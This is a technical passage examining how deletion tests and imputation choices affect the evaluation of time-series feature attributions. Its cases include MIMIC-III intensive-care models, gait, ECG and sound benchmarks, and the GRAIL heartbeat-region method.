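A deletion test needs an imputer of its own to fill the gaps. If the readings in $S$ stay, the fall in the output is

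$$f(x) - \hat v_{\text{test}}(S),$$

where $\hat v_{\text{test}}(S)$ is the estimate of $v(S)$ that the test's fill produces. The attributions come from another estimate of the same kind. An analyst who runs the test to find the best imputer must already trust the one inside the test.

Tests on hospital data often replace a removed reading by carrying the last value forward. Suppose a patient's blood pressure drops from 120 to 84 at hour 10 and stays there. Removing the reading at hour 10 replaces 84 with 120, and the predicted risk may fall. Removing the reading at hour 15 replaces 84 with 84, so the prediction doesn't change, even if the model relies heavily on that reading. Explanations that mark the moment of a change therefore score higher than those that mark a lasting abnormality.

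Carrying a value forward can also create off-distribution inputs. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, warn that a classifier's output on such masked series is unreliable. Their method, TimeX++, trains a network to turn the masked series into a realistic one. The training also pushes the classifier's output on the rebuilt series towards the original prediction. This helps find a short explanation, but using the rebuilt series to estimate $v(S)$ would bias the estimate towards the original prediction.

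Tests on simulated series show how poorly deletion scores can match the accuracy of attributions. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) hid a pattern, such as a pulse or a sine wave, at a known place in each series. The two classes differed only in the pattern's height or length. They deleted time steps in order of attribution, once starting from the highest and once from the lowest, and compared how much the predicted probability fell each time. They also checked whether the attributions correctly located the pattern. The two kinds of score correlated only weakly and often disagreed about which class had the better explanations.

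The length experiments, where the pattern lasts 30 steps in one class and 60 in the other, suggest one reason. Deleting half of a long pattern makes the series look like the other class, so the probability should fall, but deleting part of a short pattern only makes it shorter, so the probability need not fall. Perfect attributions could therefore score well for one class and badly for the other.

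### Mortality and treatment predictions in intensive care

The best-known deletion tests for recurrent imputers use MIMIC-III, a database of about 40,000 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. In 2020, Tonekaboni and colleagues trained one recurrent network to predict death within 48 hours and another to predict treatments such as ventilation. Both networks took 8 vital signs and 20 laboratory measurements as input.

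For each patient, they removed the 50 readings with the highest scores and measured the drop in the model's AUROC. A larger drop is taken to mean a better explanation. For the mortality model, AUROC is the probability that a patient who died gets a higher predicted risk than one who survived. Leung and colleagues later repeated the mortality test with their own network, whose AUROC was 0.81 before any removal.

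| Method | Mortality, 2020 test | Treatments, 2020 test | Mortality, repeated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinIT | – | – | 0.099 |
| Dynamask | – | – | 0.082 |
| FIT | 0.133 | 0.050 | 0.073 |
| Draws from overall distribution | 0.068 | 0.025 | 0.066 |
| Uniform random values | 0.095 | 0.058 | 0.067 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.067 | 0.066 | 0.021 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.056 | 0.068 | 0.020 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.065 | 0.072 | 0.021 |

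In the 2020 mortality test, FIT's drop was almost twice that of draws from the overall distribution. For treatments, FIT ranked below every gradient method in the table, including GradientSHAP, which uses gradients to approximate Shapley values. When the mortality test was repeated, FIT's lead over draws from the overall distribution shrank from 0.065 to 0.007, which is about the size of the variation between training runs.

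The choice of patients may explain part of this. For the 2020 mortality test, Tonekaboni and colleagues kept only patients whose predicted risk changed by more than 0.85 during the stay. These patients suit FIT, which is designed to find readings that explain such changes. For treatments, they selected patients with a high average likelihood of treatment, which can be high without any sudden change.

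Another test removed the top 5% of readings across all patients. Removing the readings FIT ranked highest lowered the mortality model's AUROC by 0.046, and removing DeepLIFT's lowered it by 0.045, a negligible difference. More realistic replacement values didn't always help either. In the 2020 test of the top 50 readings, uniform random values did better than draws from the data for both models, although the error ranges overlap for the mortality model.

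Another complication is that AUROC depends on which patients died. If a misleading reading raises a survivor's predicted risk, the reading is important to the model, but removing it improves the AUROC. Leung and colleagues therefore also measured the average change in the prediction, which doesn't depend on who died. WinIT and Dynamask scored nearly the same on this measure, at 0.079 and 0.076, although WinIT did clearly better on AUROC.

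### Three rules for masking a reading

Neighbouring readings are so similar that a deletion test usually has to mask a stretch of them. Leung and colleagues compared three rules for deciding how long the stretch should be:

- END masks the marked reading and every later reading of the same feature.
- STD stops masking once the feature has moved more than one standard deviation away from the first masked reading.
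- STD-BAL applies STD down the ranking until it has masked a fixed number of readings.

END is the rule from the FIT paper. On a 48-hour chart, marking blood pressure at hour 10 masks 39 readings, while marking it at hour 40 masks only 9. An explanation can benefit from this without describing the model at all. If it always ranked the second hour of all 28 features highest, END would overwrite 1,316 of the chart's 1,344 readings with the values from the first hour, using only 28 of the 50 allowed removals.

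STD reduces this advantage. Suppose the pressure is 84 at hour 10, returns above 104 at hour 16, and has a standard deviation of 20. STD then masks six readings instead of 39. STD-BAL also equalises the amount of masking across explanations, but Leung and colleagues point out that a fixed total is also biased, because it covers less of signals spread over many hours.

Under the END rule, the gradient methods were far behind FIT and the two random fills, but their relative standing changed under STD and STD-BAL. Integrated gradients mostly marked the final hours as important, and END masks very little there. Leung and colleagues suggest that gradients shrink as they pass back through a recurrent network, so early readings get scores that are too low. But a network may also rely mainly on recent readings, in which case an accurate explanation would do badly under END.

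WinIT came first under all three rules, which is better evidence than a win under one. Its AUROC drop for the top 50 readings was 0.099 under END and about a quarter smaller, 0.076, under STD, which uses shorter masks. All three rules hide runs of consecutive readings of one feature, much as WinIT does when it computes its scores. The results don't show whether WinIT would still lead if the test filled in the hidden readings from a distribution conditioned on the other vital signs.

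### Gait, heart and sound recordings

Besides simulations, the MotionBench-XAI benchmark of Papillon and colleagues includes three real tasks. Two networks grade the severity of Parkinson's symptoms from the movement of 17 joints during walking. A third network distinguishes normal 12-lead electrocardiograms from those of patients with a heart attack, and a fourth sorts five-second sound clips into 50 classes.

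The benchmark scores each explanation in two ways, and higher is better for both. The faithfulness correlation compares the summed attributions of the units that are hidden with the fall in the model's output, across many coalitions. The deletion curve hides units one after another, starting with the highest attribution, and averages the falls in output. The next table shows the first gait network, with each recording divided into four time windows.

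| Fill | Gait, correlation | Gait, curve | Heart, correlation | Heart, curve | Sound, correlation | Sound, curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.86 | −0.14 | 0.88 | 0.19 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Mean | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.88 | 0.19 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Marginal draws | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.91 | 0.18 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| VAEAC | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Flow matching | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

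For gait, marginal draws have the best correlation and mean fills have the best curve. The same methods are best for the second gait network, scoring 0.95 and 0.35 respectively. For heart recordings, marginal draws again have the best correlation, but VAEAC has by far the best curve. The sound clips are the only data for which one method is best on both measures, and only when the units are windows. When the units are frequency bands, VAEAC has the best correlation and marginal draws have the best curve.

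The gait results also rest on very few people. Each of the three test groups contains the recordings of one person, whose data were not used to train the network. The first network graded 97% and 100% of the recordings correctly for two of these people but 24% for the third, which is worse than guessing among three grades. Papillon and colleagues included it in the benchmark because its accuracy over all three groups was 70%. About a third of the gait explanations therefore describe a network that failed at its task.

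### What happens when each method uses its own fill

Papillon and colleagues compute the falls in output with the same imputer that produced the explanation, so the test differs slightly between methods. With only four windows, the benchmark evaluates every coalition, so the attributions are the exact Shapley values for the imputer's estimates of $v(S)$. The correlation cannot detect errors in these estimates, because the same errors affect both the attributions and the falls in output.

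The earlier model $2x_1$ illustrates this at the input (1, 1) with a true correlation of 0.8. With correct conditional imputation, hiding $x_1$ changes the output by 0.4, hiding $x_2$ doesn't change it, and hiding both changes it by 2. The table gives the resulting scores for this imputer and two incorrect ones.

| Correlation the imputer learned | Attributions | Faithfulness correlation | Deletion curve |
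|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (marginal) | (2, 0) | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.95 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 (correct) | (1.2, 0.8) | 0.87 | 1.2 |

The imputer that best estimates the conditional value function gets the worst score on both measures. When two features carry the same information, hiding either one has little effect, but hiding both has a large effect. No pair of attributions can add up to all of these effects. Marginal imputation removes this overlap, so for a linear model the effects of hiding each feature add up exactly to the effect of hiding both.

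The faithfulness correlation therefore measures how nearly the effects of hiding units add up under a particular fill. This is probably part of why marginal draws lead on gait. Under good conditional imputation, any visible window can largely make up for the hidden ones, as in the simulated walks. The effects then don't add up, which would lower VAEAC's correlation even if its fills were perfect.

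The two measures can also conflict for the same explanation. When the units are joints, zero fills have a correlation of 0.91 for the first gait network but a deletion curve of −0.08, which means that hiding the highest-ranked joints slightly raised the network's confidence on average. A zero places a joint at the origin, so hiding all the joints collapses the body to a single point. If the network is more confident about that point than about the real walk, the attributions must add up to a negative number, but they can still correlate with the changes in output.

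### Checking the fills themselves

Papillon and colleagues also tested the imputers directly, which is not possible with a deletion score. They hid one unit of a recording, averaged eight imputations of it and correlated the average with the real values. They compared this correlation with those from two simpler alternatives: copying the most similar visible unit, and running the imputer with the whole recording hidden.

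On 12-lead heart recordings, VAEAC could reconstruct a missing lead from the others, with a correlation of 0.96, because all the leads record the same heart at the same time. Hiding a time window instead removed that stretch from every lead, and the correlation fell to 0.05.

| Imputer | Recovery, hidden lead | Deletion curve, leads | Recovery, hidden window | Deletion curve, windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
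| VAEAC | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Flow matching | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Zero | – | 0.47 | – | 0.19 |

VAEAC performs best in the deletion test on windows, even though the values it fills in are almost unrelated to the real ones. On leads, its fills are nearly perfect, but it performs slightly worse than filling with zeros. The more accurate fills on leads produce a weaker deletion curve because an imputer that can restore a missing lead should leave the prediction almost unchanged.

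The filled windows may look realistic despite a recovery of 0.05, because plausible heartbeats that arrive a fraction of a second early or late would also correlate poorly with the real ones. But VAEAC's deletion score of 0.59 would be just as high if its fills contained strange shapes that led the classifier to predict the other diagnosis. Determining whether the fills are realistic would require looking at them or testing whether their rhythm and wave shapes match the patient's.

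The check is less informative for gait. VAEAC recovered hidden joints almost perfectly, but so did the version given none of the recording, with a correlation of 0.99. Walking is so regular that the test can't show whether the imputer used the visible joints. For sound clips, VAEAC recovered hidden frequency bands with a correlation of 0.87, against 0.75 with everything hidden, so it used some information from the visible bands. For time windows, the correlation was only 0.31. Analysts can run this check before computing any attributions and use the result to decide whether to switch to other units or a simpler fill.

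### Heartbeat regions as units

GRAIL, the region-based method that Menadjiev and colleagues published in October 2026, divides a heartbeat into the units a cardiologist uses, such as the P wave, the QRS complex (the sharp spike when the main chambers contract) and the T wave. It describes each region by a few features, such as its average level, slope and peak height. It then computes Owen values, a version of Shapley values that keeps each region's features together in the ordering, so their attributions add up to the region's attribution.

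To remove a region, GRAIL does the following:

1. Draw new values for the region's features from a reference group, by default normal heartbeats.
2. Use a Gaussian process to draw a curve with those features. This model treats the points of the curve as jointly Gaussian and makes neighbouring points similar.
3. Condition the curve on the eight samples at either side, so that it joins the rest of the beat smoothly.
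4. Run the classifier on the completed beat, and average over several draws.

The joins are realistic, but the new T wave does not depend on the shape of the QRS complex beyond the samples at its edge. Menadjiev and colleagues tried a conditional version that drew a region's missing features to fit its known ones. This changed how credit was divided among the features within a region, but not the region's total. When GRAIL compares regions, it hides each one entirely, leaving no known features inside it to condition on. In these comparisons, its fills are therefore closer to marginal draws with smooth edges than to full conditional imputation.

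CausalConceptTS, a 2025 method by Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff, also generates replacements for removed parts of a series, but it imputes over full recordings. Menadjiev and colleagues chose to generate one region at a time, partly to save computation, but GRAIL still took a median of about 13 seconds per heartbeat. On another heart dataset, with a smaller sampling budget, using three leads instead of one raised the time from 2.4 to 94 seconds.

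GRAIL can also compare the importance of the signal with that of a patient's other data. For a classifier that detects left-ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle, the average size of the attribution was 1.66 for age and 1.43 for the QRS complex, in log odds. Age ranked above every region of the waveform in 62.5% of cases. As a check, replacing age alone with a typical value lowered the log odds by 1.15 on average, close to age's average attribution of 1.27. An explanation limited to the waveform would not have shown the classifier's dependence on age.

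### GRAIL under two kinds of removal

Menadjiev and colleagues score every method on real data with two tests, as they do on the simulated series. One test regenerates the removed region, as GRAIL does. The other, which they call neutral, replaces it with off-distribution material. Both measure how well the ranking of the attributions matches the changes in the model's output. The table compares GRAIL with the best of twelve other methods on the four real datasets. Where cardiologists have marked regions, the comparison uses those.

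| Dataset | GRAIL, regenerated | Best other, regenerated | GRAIL, neutral | Best other, neutral | Others ahead of GRAIL, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-channel heartbeats | 0.828 | 0.662 | 0.374 | 0.517 | 8 of 12 |
| Hypertrophy heartbeats | 0.657 | 0.463 | 0.535 | 0.611 | 3 of 12 |
| Engine sensor | 0.864 | 0.093 | 0.048 | 0.410 | 12 of 12 |
| Semiconductor sensor | 0.542 | 0.113 | −0.079 | 0.335 | 10 of 12 |

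The paper says that GRAIL still wins on real data when features are removed the way the other methods remove them, but its own table contradicts this. On single-channel heartbeats, the two versions of WindowSHAP score 0.506 and 0.517 in the neutral test, well above GRAIL's 0.374, and GRAIL doesn't lead on any of the other real datasets either. The detailed discussion compares GRAIL with only two methods, and GRAIL beats one and trails the other. The paper's conclusion, that GRAIL almost matches the other methods on heartbeats, is closer to the results.

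The neutral test isn't really neutral, since most of the other methods also use off-distribution fills. Neither GRAIL's low scores there nor its high scores with regenerated regions show whether its explanations are right. WindowSHAP's ranking holds up better than GRAIL's when the kind of removal changes. On single-channel heartbeats, one version of WindowSHAP scores 0.625 with GRAIL's removal and 0.506 with splices, whereas GRAIL's score falls by more than half. The engine-sensor results are more extreme, as GRAIL's ranking fits one test very well and has almost no relation to the other.

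### A generator with the wrong uncertainty

An explanation could score well on a test with regenerated regions even if the generator is poor, because the generator's mistakes affect both the explanation and the test. Menadjiev and colleagues therefore compared the generator's predicted distributions with real values. If the distributions are accurate, about 20% of real values should fall below the predicted 20th percentile and about half below the predicted median.

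The largest gap between the expected and actual shares of real values below a predicted percentile was 0.23 for heartbeats with marked regions and 0.39 for simulated series. With a gap of 0.23, for example, 43% of real values could fall below the predicted 20th percentile. The generator's uncertainty estimates were therefore badly wrong, even though GRAIL had the best score on both datasets when the test regenerated the regions. With a nonlinear classifier, this miscalibration can bias $v(S)$ directly.

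In tests on simulated series, they also replaced the Gaussian process with two learned generators. With a variational autoencoder, the score with regenerated regions fell from 0.66 to 0.61, and the neutral score rose from −0.09 to 0.34. With a diffusion model, these scores were 0.43 and 0.44, though the sampling budget was much smaller.

Menadjiev and colleagues think the learned generators drift towards fills like those from a splice, and they keep the Gaussian process as the default. The results could also mean that the Gaussian process gives rankings that hold only for its own smooth curves. Their calibration check can't tell which explanation is right, because it requires a probability density that neither learned generator provides. Comparing many draws from each generator with held-out heartbeats would be a more direct test.
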